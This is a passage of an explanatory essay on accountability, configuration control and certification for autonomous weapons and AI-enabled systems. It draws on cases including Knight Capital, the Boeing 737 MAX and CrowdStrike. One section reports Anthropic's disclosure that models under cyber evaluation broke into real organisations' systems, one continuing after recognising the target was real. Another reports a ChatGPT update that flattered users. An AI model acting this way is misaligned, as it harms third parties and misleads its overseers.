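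The directive does not require a human in the loop, although many people, including some Pentagon officials, believe it does. Michael Horowitz explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that it requires "appropriate levels" of human judgement over the use of force, which a person can exercise before launch. His example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980. A person normally controls it, but if more missiles are coming than anyone could track, the operator can switch it to an automatic mode, and that decision is the human judgement. Horowitz's former office in the Pentagon wrote the 2023 version of the directive, so he is defending his own work, but he is also well placed to know what it was supposed to mean.

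The Phalanx is easy to justify because it defends one ship against objects flying at it. Horowitz argues that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to use an autonomous weapon without weakening accountability. An autonomous tank would be much harder to justify because it could meet a wide variety of circumstances and targets.

The 2023 text is probably still in force, as no new version appears to have been made public. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that it had 90 days to do so. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also reports a deadline in early September. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how he would manage the risks of any revision that shortened testing or reduced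 the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement.

But the Pentagon could have changed its rules quietly. It made no announcement in April when it approved a new doctrine on choosing targets. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the doctrine envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". If that is true, it is current practice, since the directive does not require it.

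### Carey's battlefield map

In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, proposes a more detailed way to set bounds for armed drones. He argues that a person can approve each attack only with a working radio link, time to decide and attention to spare, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. A Ukrainian commander describes a zone about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front where drones make movement almost suicidal. Jamming routinely cuts operators' links there, and the operator often has no further role once the drone locks on to a target, hundreds of metres before impact.

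Carey wants commanders to make their decisions earlier, while they still have time to think. They would first select a program for the drone that specifies the types of target it may attack, the rules it follows and how much it may do alone. Navies already do this on warships with the Aegis air-defence system, where the commander chooses among "doctrines" that give the system more or less autonomy against different threats, rather than approving every interception.

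A single program suits a ship better than a drone, because in one flight a drone may cross a village, a friendly platoon's position and an empty stretch of enemy territory. A program cautious enough for the village would leave most of the drone's abilities unused over the empty territory, and the commander may have no communications link to change the program during the flight.

Carey's solution is to load a map before launch. Commanders divide the area into cells, classify the risk in each, and set a ceiling on autonomy there for a limited time. Each type of drone also carries certified ratings, which express how much confidence the military has in its ability to carry out each program. Carey describes the scheme in words, but it amounts to three conditions. A drone may attack without asking only if

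- *r* ≥ *c*, where *r* is its certified rating for the program and *c* is the rating the cell demands;
- *t*₀ ≤ *t* < *t*₁, where *t* is the time now and the cell is open from *t*₀ to *t*₁;
- *e* ≤ *m*, where *e* is the possible error in its position and *m* is the error the cell can tolerate.

With invented ratings from 1 to 5, a drone rated 3 for attacking tanks might carry this map:

| Cell | Open | Rating needed to attack alone | What the drone may do |
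|---|---|---|---|
| Empty enemy ground | 22:00 to 04:00 | 2 | Attack tanks by itself |
| Farmland with scattered houses | 22:00 to 02:00 | 4 | Attack only under direct human control |
| Hospital and nearby streets | 22:00 to 04:00 | 5 | Attack only under direct human control |

The drone changes its behaviour when it crosses a boundary on the map or at a set time, without needing a message from anyone. When a cell's time runs out, the most restrictive mode applies until someone loads a new designation.

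Carey does not specify what a drone does in that mode. A car can stop at the roadside, but a drone carrying explosives might have to fly home, circle until its battery runs out or crash in a field, any of which could endanger someone. If jamming prevents anyone from loading a new designation, the drone may also be useless for the rest of its flight. A commander worried about wasting drones would then be tempted to keep cells open longer than the intelligence justifies.

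The idea has precedents on land as well as at sea. Armed forces already use "kill boxes" (areas that a commander opens to attack for a set period) and no-fire areas (where attacks are forbidden or need special permission). Carey proposes adding a limit on autonomy to these measures. His article is an opinion piece, and he reports no trial of the scheme.

The map records a commander's judgement about how risky a place is, how much a machine may do there alone, and for how long. "Every boundary has an author, a rating, a timestamp, and an expiry," Carey writes. Suppose a drone destroys a farmer's tractor in a cell marked as empty. Investigators could ask the intelligence staff whether the cell was correctly classified when it was drawn, the testers whether the drone's rating was honestly earned, and the commander whether military need justified opening the cell. The answers would also help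 a court apply command responsibility.

Investigators would still need to know whether the drone followed the map. An attack drone usually destroys its own log on impact, so the military would have to transmit or copy the log beforehand, which is difficult under jamming.

### How drift uses up a safety margin

A drone that has lost satellite navigation can use inertial navigation, which estimates its position from measurements of its own acceleration and rotation. Small errors in those measurements accumulate, so the estimate drifts until the drone corrects it, for example by recognising a landmark.

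Suppose the possible error grows by 2% of the distance flown, and the commander has left a safety margin of 100 metres between the drone's permitted area and the nearest houses. The drone uses up the margin after

100 m ÷ 0.02 = 5,000 m

or 5 kilometres without a fix. At 100 km/h that takes three minutes. From then on the drone may be over the houses while its instruments put it inside the permitted area, so it has to restrict itself.

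The result depends heavily on what the 2% means. If it is the typical error, many drones will drift further than that, and the military might plan for three times as much drift. The margin would then be used up in less than 1.7 kilometres of flight. Real inertial errors also depend on time and on how the drone turns, so the testers would have to measure them for each model. Carey accepts that drift is a problem but considers it measurable, and would not certify a drone to act alone in a cell that needs more accuracy than the drone has.

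Drift also limits how small the cells can be. After 25 kilometres without a position fix, the error in this example could reach 500 metres. The drone's instruments could then confirm that it was inside a cell one kilometre wide only if they placed it at the exact centre. The drone could not follow a finer map, such as one drawn to protect a single street.

### Whether control can come before the event

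Some critics of autonomous weapons would say that a commander who has marked out a drone's operating area and launched it has given up control. According to Human Rights Watch, "Humans should exercise control over individual attacks, not simply overall operations."

Nathan Wood (2026), who studies the ethics of autonomous weapons at Hamburg University of Technology, thinks this standard is effectively a ban. It would rule out future drones and anti-missile systems that have defended ships and vehicles for decades. He argues that control can be meaningful even if nobody can influence the weapon after launch. A person who sets a thermostat in the morning controls the temperature all day. If a colleague visits in the afternoon and falls ill from the cold, the person may be at fault for not thinking of her, but the thermostat was still under control.

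Wood's main military example is a weapon that finds tanks by radar, sound and vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out. Hardware also sets limits, since a weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and thinks people need to be in the policy loop.

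This is persuasive as an account of control, but it depends on Wood's stated assumptions that the people using the weapon act in good faith and that the weapon does not continue to learn during its mission. The commander also has to know about the bulldozers, just as the hospital had to learn about the older scanners before it could set a suitable bound.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes making such decisions more carefully through an "advance control directive" for autonomous systems that act too fast for people to follow, too slowly to hold their attention, or in numbers too large to supervise. The idea is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. Before signing a control directive, the decision-makers would work with the system in trials, exercises and simulations. They could slow down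 a cyber defence that reacts in milliseconds and examine each step, or speed up months of undersea surveillance. Devitt does not specify the legal or operational limits that a directive should contain, which would differ for each system.

The comparison with medicine is imperfect. Patients make decisions about their own bodies, while a commander authorises harm to other people who have not consented. When a care directive takes effect, a doctor is also present who can see whether the circumstances are what the patient had in mind. Nobody can make that check for a drone that has lost its link, so its directive has to anticipate far more.

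### When bounds fail

Operating bounds can fail because the system cannot detect when it has exceeded them. On 25 February 1991, an American Patriot battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Congressional auditors found that the battery's computer had been running for about 100 hours. A tiny rounding error in its time calculation had grown with every hour, so the system searched for the missile nearly 700 metres from the correct position. The battery in effect had a time limit, but it could not detect when it had passed it. Four days before the attack, the Army had warned users about "very long run times" without telling them how long that was.

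Time is the easiest condition for a machine to check. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by a second or two a day, so a drone can reliably detect when a cell has expired even if it can't determine its position. Position is harder to check, and false satellite signals broadcast by an enemy may make the drone register that it is still in an open cell after it has left. The most important condition is the absence of civilians, which the drone may not be able to sense at all. It checks its position on the map instead, which works only if the map is right.

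The map may be wrong from the start. If the US military had drawn its cells in Minab from data more than ten years old, it might have marked the school as part of the naval compound that once surrounded it. A drone following that map exactly would have been permitted to attack the school. A map that is correct at 22:00 may also be out of date by midnight if a family returns to collect its belongings. An expiry time limits how long an outdated classification can do damage, but it does not protect a family that returns while the cell is still open.

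These cases weaken accountability less than they weaken safety. The officer who classified the cell can explain which images they used and how old the images were, and the commander can explain why two hours was not enough and six hours was acceptable. This is only true if the military keeps the intelligence behind each cell along with the cell itself. If the record only read "low risk, approved 21:40", a reviewer would know who to ask but could not check whether the answer was honest.

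Harm can also occur when every operating condition is met. The fatal Uber crash in Tempe happened on a route that the company's cars drove routinely, so almost any bounds the company might have set would have included it. The software failed at something it should have been able to do there. Likewise, a drone may mistake a bulldozer for a tank at night, in an open cell, during the one week when a builder is working late. Whoever permitted its use accepted that this would happen occasionally. Someone has to answer for that choice, and bounds alone do not determine whether it should be the tester who certified the drone, the commander who opened the cell or the official who approved the weapon. A drone may also operate outside its bounds because somebody loaded the wrong map, which is a matter for configuration control.

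### Whether advance approval is too coarse

The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, take feasible precautions, and refrain from an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Critics doubt that anyone can judge this for a whole area hours beforehand. Destroying a headquarters might justify a risk to a nearby house that destroying one lorry would not, and a commander cannot know in advance which of them a drone will find.

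Wood replies that in law an "attack" can mean a larger operation and need not mean each strike. Carey replies that these legal judgements largely concern the surroundings: where civilians are, where the military advantage lies and what a strike there would risk. Military staffs already gather that information. He also thinks approving each strike is often a pretence, because an operator who accepts a machine's targets within seconds is approving them in name only. Cells can be as large or as small as people need to review them properly.

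Carey is right that a careful decision about a place can be better than a hurried one about a target. But officers may have to hurry decisions about places too, because there are so many cells. A stretch of front 20 kilometres long and 25 kilometres deep contains 500 cells of one square kilometre. If each expires after six hours, officers have to renew 2,000 a day, which would give one commander about 43 seconds for each. They could group similar cells, leave most of them closed, or share the work among several officers. Carey would also welcome maps drafted by AI once it classifies cells better than people do, as long as people make the decision. But an officer who approves hundreds of those drafts in a shift could also end up signing them without properly checking them.

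Soldiers who surrender are a harder problem for his reply. The law forbids attacking them or soldiers too badly wounded to fight. A cell with no civilians can still contain both, and nobody can mark on a map where someone will surrender two hours later. Restricting the drone to tanks and other vehicles would reduce this risk but not remove it, since crews sometimes climb out. Advance approval is therefore much easier to defend for attacks on vehicles in empty country than for attacks on people anywhere.

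The Red Cross has called for similar legal limits, which would ban the use of autonomous weapons against people and confine them to military objectives, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Before a conference in Geneva in November 2026, government experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but not on whether those rules should be binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. Because every member state has to agree, the conference gave itself two more years.

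## Checking that the system in use is the one approved

A drone can follow its map exactly and still attack the wrong place because somebody loaded last week's map. Any approval can fail in a similar way, because the system in use may not be the one that was approved. When the hospital's medical director signs for the scan program, he approves the version and settings that the hospital tested. If a technician later installs an update or changes a setting, the director has to answer for a system he never approved. Configuration control is meant to prevent this, or at least reveal it.

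### Baselines and the four activities

Aircraft and missile builders used configuration control long before AI. ISO's *Quality management — Guidelines for configuration management* (2017) defines a baseline as approved information that fixes a product's characteristics at a point in time and serves as the reference from then on. The hospital's baseline would list the program, its weights, its settings, the scanners it works with, the test results and the director's approval.

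Four activities keep the baseline useful:

| Activity | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| Identify the parts | Lists everything that could change how the program sorts scans |
| Control changes | Assesses each proposed change and approves or rejects it before anyone installs it |
| Record status | Keeps a current list of which changes are proposed, approved and installed |
| Audit | Inspects the running program to see whether it matches the list |

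A NASA software guidebook also lists four configuration management activities. The American *National Consensus Standard for Configuration Management* lists five, because it includes planning.

Under the ISO guidelines, whoever approves a change should first verify that it is necessary, its consequences are acceptable, the documents are in order and the plan for carrying it out is satisfactory. The guidelines list verifying the finished work as a separate job. A small hospital might give both jobs to one person, but that person would then be checking their own decision.

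The audit is the easiest activity to skip. The other three can leave perfect paperwork about a program that nobody is running.

### The parts of an AI-enabled system

Much of what determines an AI system's behaviour does not look like software, so organisations may leave it off the list:

| Part | Example of a change | Why people may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The supplier retrains the model on new scans | The screens look the same |
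| Prompt | An administrator adds "keep answers short" to a chatbot's standing instructions | It is ordinary text that many people can edit |
| Threshold | A department lowers the score at which a scan counts as urgent | It is one number on a settings page |
| Tool permissions | Somebody lets an agent send emails as well as read them | Another team manages access |
| Data feed | A scanner's manufacturer changes how it compresses images | Nobody touched the program |
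| Hosted model | The provider replaces the model behind the same name | It happens on another company's computers |

Anyone who holds the supplier's update key may be able to change several of these at once.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends that organisations assign version numbers to prompts, search indexes, tool definitions and safety policies, and record who changed each one and when. Its example is a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank has to find out which version of the chatbot was answering customers that day, which prompt and settings it used, whether anyone had applied an emergency fix, and who had approved each of these. Ojewale and colleagues say that in many organisations these facts are scattered across engineers' logs, configuration files and email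 threads.

### Digests, signatures and attestation

A *digest* is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Identical files always produce the same digest, and changing a single character produces a different one. With a modern method, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same digest. The hospital can therefore check whether the program on the ward is the one it tested by comparing their digests.

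That comparison fails if an attacker can replace both the program and the approved digest. A *digital signature* protects against this. The approver signs the digest with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the secret key signed it and that it hasn't changed since.

The hospital still has to trust the computer on the ward to report its own digest honestly. *Attestation* addresses this with a protected chip:

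1. As the computer starts, it records in the chip a digest of each piece of software before running it.
2. The hospital's central server sends the computer a new random number.
3. The chip signs the recorded digests together with that number.
4. The server verifies the signature, compares the digests with the approved list and refuses to send scans if they differ.

The random number stops someone from replaying a genuine report from last month. The hospital has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the report covers only what the computer measured. If the computer measured the program at startup but not the weights the program loaded a minute later, someone could replace the weights without changing the report.

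### What a match leaves open

A matching digest shows only that the program in use is the same as the approved one. If the hospital's testing missed a fault, every ward's copy will have that fault. Rebuilding a program from the same source code can change its digest without changing what it does, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the program is dangerous.

The digest may also cover too little. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) examines approvals for files that rely on other files. Suppose the director approves a file that tells the program to "use the threshold in the settings file". Someone can edit the settings file, and the approved file will still match. The paper calls everything that can steer a task its authority set, *A*. If *S* is the set of files that the digest covers, an approval is sound when

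*S* ⊇ *A*

and exact when *S* = *A*. The hospital could be safe and include every file on the computer, but then correcting a spelling mistake on a help page would cancel the approval. Staff who see false alarms every week may start to ignore them.

A version can also lose its approval without changing. Suppose the hospital withdraws version 4.1 because of the problem with older scanners, and a technician restores it after version 4.2 crashes. Its digest still matches a version the director once signed for, so the digest alone doesn't reveal the withdrawal. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) therefore separates software's identity from its permission to act, and gives each installation its own permission. The hospital's list of approved digests would also need to show withdrawals.

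The rules may change while the software stays the same. If doctors adopt a new guideline on which lung conditions are urgent, a model trained on the old guideline becomes out of date. *Change-Provenant Supervision* (2026) deals with this by recording which training examples depend on which rule. When a rule changes, the developer replaces the affected examples, trains a new model and checks that the examples it kept still satisfy the current rules. The paper distinguishes this check from comparing digests, which can only establish that the files are the same.

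### The record that joins a version to a decision

Digests become useful for accountability when a record connects them to people. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, suggests six items that could make a decision to install software traceable. In the hospital they might look like this:

| Field | Hospital's entry | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact digest | Digest of the program, weights and settings | Exactly what the approval covered |
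| Approver | The medical director | Who accepted the risk |
| Executing identity | The technician's own account | Who installed it |
| Target environment | The computers serving the six tested scanners | Where it was allowed to run |
| Authorisation | A permit for one installation, valid until Friday | Whether the technician had permission at the time |
| Power to roll back | The senior radiologist on each shift | Who could have restored the previous version that night |

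If the whole department shares one account, the third entry won't identify anyone. Jarmak recommends choosing a real action and testing whether each person named as accountable could reject it, stop it and, where their role includes this, reverse it. She calls the evidence for this part of her book thin, and cites no strong study showing that matching accountability to control improves results.

A computer can enforce part of the record. *Loop Engineering* (2026), a paper on AI agents that write software, treats a human approval as a receipt that works once. The system accepts it only if

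trusted approver ∧ right target ∧ *v* = *H* ∧ permitted action ∧ unused ∧ unexpired

where *v* is the version on the receipt, *H* is the version about to run and ∧ means "and". If the agent changes one line after the approval, *v* no longer equals *H* and it has to ask again. Permission to install something on a test computer doesn't extend to the computers that customers use.

Real records often lack this connection. *The Artifact Promotion Control Model* (2026), a case study of one deployment system, found a deployment record for every server and an approval in a discussion forum, but neither contained a digest, and nobody ran an integrity check. The records could show that someone had approved a version with a certain label, but not that the servers were running the same files. On paper, different people built the software, released it and managed its passwords, but the release engineer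 also had access to the environment where it ran.

### Knight Capital's missing server

Knight Capital, a trading firm, handled roughly a tenth of all trading in American shares. In July 2012 it began installing new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure that followed. Knight accepted the Commission's order without admitting or denying most of its findings. The software did not include a trained model, but an AI-enabled system could fail in the same way.

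A technician missed one server. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once switched on Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg.

Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not retest the old function, so the eighth server kept sending orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades:

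4,000,000 ÷ 212 ≈ 18,900 trades for each order

Knight lost more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working. This restored the previous version, but customers' orders still carried the flag, so those servers began running Power Peg too. The old version was safe only if no order carried that flag. Before restoring it, Knight needed to know what else had changed since it was last in use.

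The regulator concluded that a written procedure requiring a simple double-check could have prevented the event. Comparing digests across the eight servers would have been one such check and would have taken seconds. An enforced operating bound could also have limited the loss. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the orders.

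Knight's chief executive had to certify every year that the firm's risk controls complied with the regulator's rule. In March 2012 he signed a statement that Knight had "processes" to comply. The regulator found the certification defective, because having a process does not mean the controls work. It accepted that the wording was a drafting error he had not noticed. He had relied on a report in which eight senior employees signed statements with a similar error.

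The chief executive was certifying controls that nobody had compared with the risks of the software in use. The reviews behind the certificate had not considered whether the order system could malfunction or how Knight installed new code, so better wording in the certificate would not have saved the firm.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

At Knight, one server was running the wrong version. Boeing 737 MAX aircraft ran the version that Boeing intended and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified, but the safety assessment described an earlier design.

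The software was a flight-control function called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. Boeing first designed it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It needed signs of trouble from two kinds of measurement, the angle of the wing to the oncoming air and the force of the turn, and it could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights revealed a handling problem at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the requirement for a high turning force and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees:

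2.5 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 4.2 times as much movement

MCAS also now depended on a single sensor for the angle of the wing, so one faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing did not redo the formal safety assessment for the more powerful version. The people who made and tested the change knew about it, as did some of the FAA's flight-test staff. But the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing the change to the FAA. Key FAA certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general they had been unaware of the change.

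Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the aircraft, dealt with those training officials. In March 2016 he had asked them to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, on the basis that it operated only far outside normal flight. In a simulator that November, he found it operating at low speed and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors charged him with fraud in 2021, arguing that he then hid the change from the FAA. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not told him about it and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours. He was the only person prosecutors charged over the crashes.

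Comparing digests would not have revealed anything wrong with MCAS. Boeing needed a rule that cancelled the safety assessment as soon as somebody changed the 0.6 figure. It also needed to notify everyone who had relied on the old figure, including the training officials, which an engineer with a list of those people could have done in one email.

### Three rules for change

Regulators can't reassess a product every time someone changes it, so they need a way to decide which changes matter. The method differs between the rules for vehicles, medical devices and high-risk AI.

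UN Regulation 156 covers software updates in cars and other vehicles and applies in the European Union, Japan and other places that have adopted it. A manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, showing that it has a sound system for managing updates. For each update, it must assess whether the change affects anything the authorities approved, such as the brakes or steering. If so, it may need to extend the approval or get a new one. The regulation also provides for a software identification number linked to the approval. An inspector can read this number from the vehicle or, in some cases, compare the software version with the manufacturer's declaration.

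The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, the data and tests it will use for each, and the benefits and risks. Suppose the scan program's supplier plans to add older scanners. The plan might require the supplier to retrain the model on at least 2,000 images from each new scanner type and to release the update only if the program catches 95% of collapsed lungs on every type. If the FDA authorises this plan, the supplier can release an update that meets these conditions without a new application. Teaching the program to detect tumours as well would fall outside the plan and would probably need a new application.

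The EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to undergo a new conformity assessment (a check that it meets the law) after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the supplier did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects whether the system complies or alters the purpose it was assessed for. A hospital that makes such a change takes on the supplier's legal duties. This could happen without the hospital realising it, for example if an administrator repurposes a program for sorting scans to decide which patients to send home.

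| | UN Regulation 156 | FDA change plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the regulator or assessor looks | At the update system, then at updates that affect an approval | Before the changes exist | At the start, and again after a substantial modification |
| Who first judges a change | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, using tests the FDA has authorised | Supplier, or whoever makes the change |
| Main weakness | The manufacturer may misjudge what an update affects | Nobody can plan for every change | "Substantial" leaves room for argument |

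The FDA's approach is the most precise, because the manufacturer has to commit to a test before it knows the result. It works best for predictable changes, such as adding a scanner. Regulation 156 makes it easiest for an outsider to identify what is installed. All three rely on the company to recognise that a change matters, which is the judgement that went wrong at Boeing. Any of them would benefit from an independent reviewer who samples the changes a company has classed as minor.

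### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

In July 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed a failure in which the approved configuration existed only as a statement in a prompt. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests of the company's models' hacking skills on simulated targets. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside company that ran the test environment. In three incidents, models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

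Neither company knew about the open connection. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, after OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The earliest incident dated from April and went undetected for roughly three months, as a letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress points out. The letter adds that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by then had not noticed either.

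If Anthropic had compared digests of the model and the prompt with an approved list, both could have matched, because the fault was in the network settings, which belonged to the other company's part of the system. A baseline for this test would have to cover the network, and the audit would have to include an attempt to connect to the internet from inside the environment before each run. Anthropic says that careful validation of this kind, or live monitoring, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

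Configuration was only part of the problem. One model kept going after recognising that it was attacking a real system, while another stopped. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. It later wrote that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Closing the connection would have protected the three organisations, but Anthropic would have learned less about how its models behave when a barrier fails.

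### Systems that keep learning

Everything so far assumes that a version stays unchanged long enough for someone to approve it. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes four degrees of adaptability in systems that run computer networks: fixed behaviour, settings that operators choose between, periodic updates from new data, and continuous adaptation. Configuration control can handle periodic updates, since each one produces a new version to test, but a system that adapts continuously may have a new version every minute, too often for someone to approve each one.

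An opinion piece in Homeland Security Newswire explains why this undermines certification for weapons. A certificate establishes that a system met certain requirements under specified conditions at one point in time. If the weapon then learns from the battlefield, it may no longer be the weapon that was certified. An enemy can also use camouflage and deception to influence what it learns. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires new testing when machine learning changes how a weapon operates, which seems hard to reconcile with learning during a mission.

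The simplest solution is to separate learning from use. The hospital could fix the weights of the program that sorts scans and train a copy on new scans. Every three months, it would test the copy and decide whether to install it. The program would adapt more slowly, but most hospitals can wait three months for an update.

Some systems, such as a filter that has to keep up with new kinds of fraud, must change too quickly for the organisation to approve each version. It can approve the learning process instead. It would specify which data the system may learn from, how far its results may move from those of the last tested version, and when it must return to that version. Both the FDA's plans and the AI Act can accommodate this, because the supplier can describe the expected changes in advance. The approval is weaker, since nobody has tested the version running at a given moment.

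Investigators will still need that version after an accident. If the weights take up 10 gigabytes and the company saves a copy every hour, it will store

24 × 10 = 240 gigabytes a day

which is affordable for most companies. They could then test the copy saved closest to the accident.

An agent that saves notes for later use or rewrites its own instructions may also behave differently next week, even if its weights have not changed. Its notes and instructions therefore belong in the baseline, or at least in the hourly copy.

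### Hosted models and silent changes

A hospital that sends questions to a model on another company's computers doesn't have the weights, so it can't calculate their digest and has to trust the provider's label. Many providers offer dated versions that they promise not to change, alongside a general name that always refers to the latest version. An organisation that has tested a dated version should use that one, but it also needs time and money to test a replacement, because providers eventually retire old versions.

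Changes can be large even if the provider considers them minor. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and began to reverse the update three days later, because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Its automated tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. The failure was in approval rather than installation, because every user received the version that OpenAI had approved.

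Customers can watch for such changes by sending the model the same set of questions every morning and comparing the answers. Language models often vary their wording, so customers have to look for a shift across many answers rather than a single difference. This method catches large changes in what the questions cover, but it may miss a change that affects one patient in a thousand.

Attestation could provide stronger evidence. With Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a service for running AI models, a user's device sends data only to servers that can prove they are running software listed in a public log. Other providers could do something similar for model weights by publishing a digest, which would not reveal the weights. Customers would still need a trustworthy way to connect the digest to the computer that answered them.

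### Urgent patches

Suppose attackers have found a way into the scan program and the supplier releases a fix that takes three weeks to test fully. Patients' records are at risk while the hospital waits, but if it installs the fix immediately, the program may start to sort scans wrongly.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update. About 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, according to Microsoft, including many in hospitals and airports. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Customers could choose to stay a version or two behind on the main program, but the faulty update was one of the small data files that CrowdStrike sent out quickly to help the software recognise new attacks, and the choice did not cover those files. Some customers therefore controlled less of their configuration than they thought.

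A hospital can prepare a faster procedure in advance. It could run a short test on the most dangerous errors, install the fix on one ward first, and have radiologists look at scans in order of arrival until the full test is finished. The approval should expire after those three weeks, so that a temporary exception doesn't become permanent because everyone forgot it. Ojewale and colleagues want organisations to record such waivers, with the reasons for them, alongside ordinary approvals.

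### The cost of retesting

Testing rare errors takes a lot of data. If the program correctly flags *n* collapsed lungs in a row, the hospital can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in a hundred when

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ 299

If one scan in a hundred shows a collapsed lung, the hospital needs about 30,000 new scans to find 300 cases. At 300 scans a day, this would take 100 days. A supplier that releases an update every month would have released three more versions by the time the results for the first arrived.

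The hospital can save time by running each new version overnight on a collection of old scans with known answers. But the collection won't include scans from next year's scanners, and a supplier that knows what is in it could, deliberately or not, adjust the program to do well on those scans. The hospital should keep the collection private and replace part of it regularly.

If every change requires 100 days of testing, people may avoid changes that would improve safety. The supplier's engineer who knows about the problem with older scanners might leave it alone because the fix would need too much testing to get approved. The faulty approved version could then remain in use for years. The FDA's plans reduce this problem for changes that the manufacturer can foresee.

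For other changes, an organisation can limit testing to what the change could plausibly affect. A new font on the screen, for example, doesn't require retesting on the 299 cases of collapsed lung. But someone has to decide what the change could affect, and they can be wrong. Boeing's engineers did not think a stronger MCAS needed a new safety assessment. Someone outside the team that made the change should make that decision, and the record should include their reasons.

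## Making an organisation answer

Between them, people at Boeing knew that the company had made MCAS more powerful and that the formal safety assessment still described the weaker version. Prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him. In January 2021 the US Justice Department had also charged Boeing itself with conspiracy to defraud the United States. It resolved that case at the time through a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends a prosecution while the company meets agreed conditions. When knowledge and control are spread across an organisation in this way, a forum may learn more by questioning the organisation itself.

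### The organisation as the actor

Corporate accountability is an organisation's duty to explain and justify its conduct as a single actor, and to bear the consequences itself. The forum does not have to find a guilty individual first. Someone must speak for the organisation, but that person may have had no part in what happened.

Suppose the family of the patient with the collapsed lung complains about the hospital. If only the medical director has to answer, he may resign, and the program may go on sorting images from old scanners under his successor. If a tribunal judges each employee separately, it may find that the purchasing manager asked too few questions, a technician skipped a check and two committee members missed meetings. Each might deserve only a warning, even though their mistakes together killed the patient. A tribunal that holds the hospital to account can treat those mistakes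 as one serious failure.

Courts have sometimes combined what individual employees know and attributed all of it to the company. In 1987 a US appeals court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England for failing to report large cash withdrawals. The trial judge had told the jury that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rules, the bank knew all of them. Other courts have been wary of this reasoning, especially for crimes that require intent, because a company could then be held to know something that nobody in it had ever understood. The reasoning would also not help with the hospital's program, because the engineer who knew about the older scanners worked for the supplier.

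An organisation has more money and more control over its systems than any one employee, and it can order its staff to share what they know. These are practical reasons to hold it to account even if one employee was clearly at fault.

### Air Canada's chatbot

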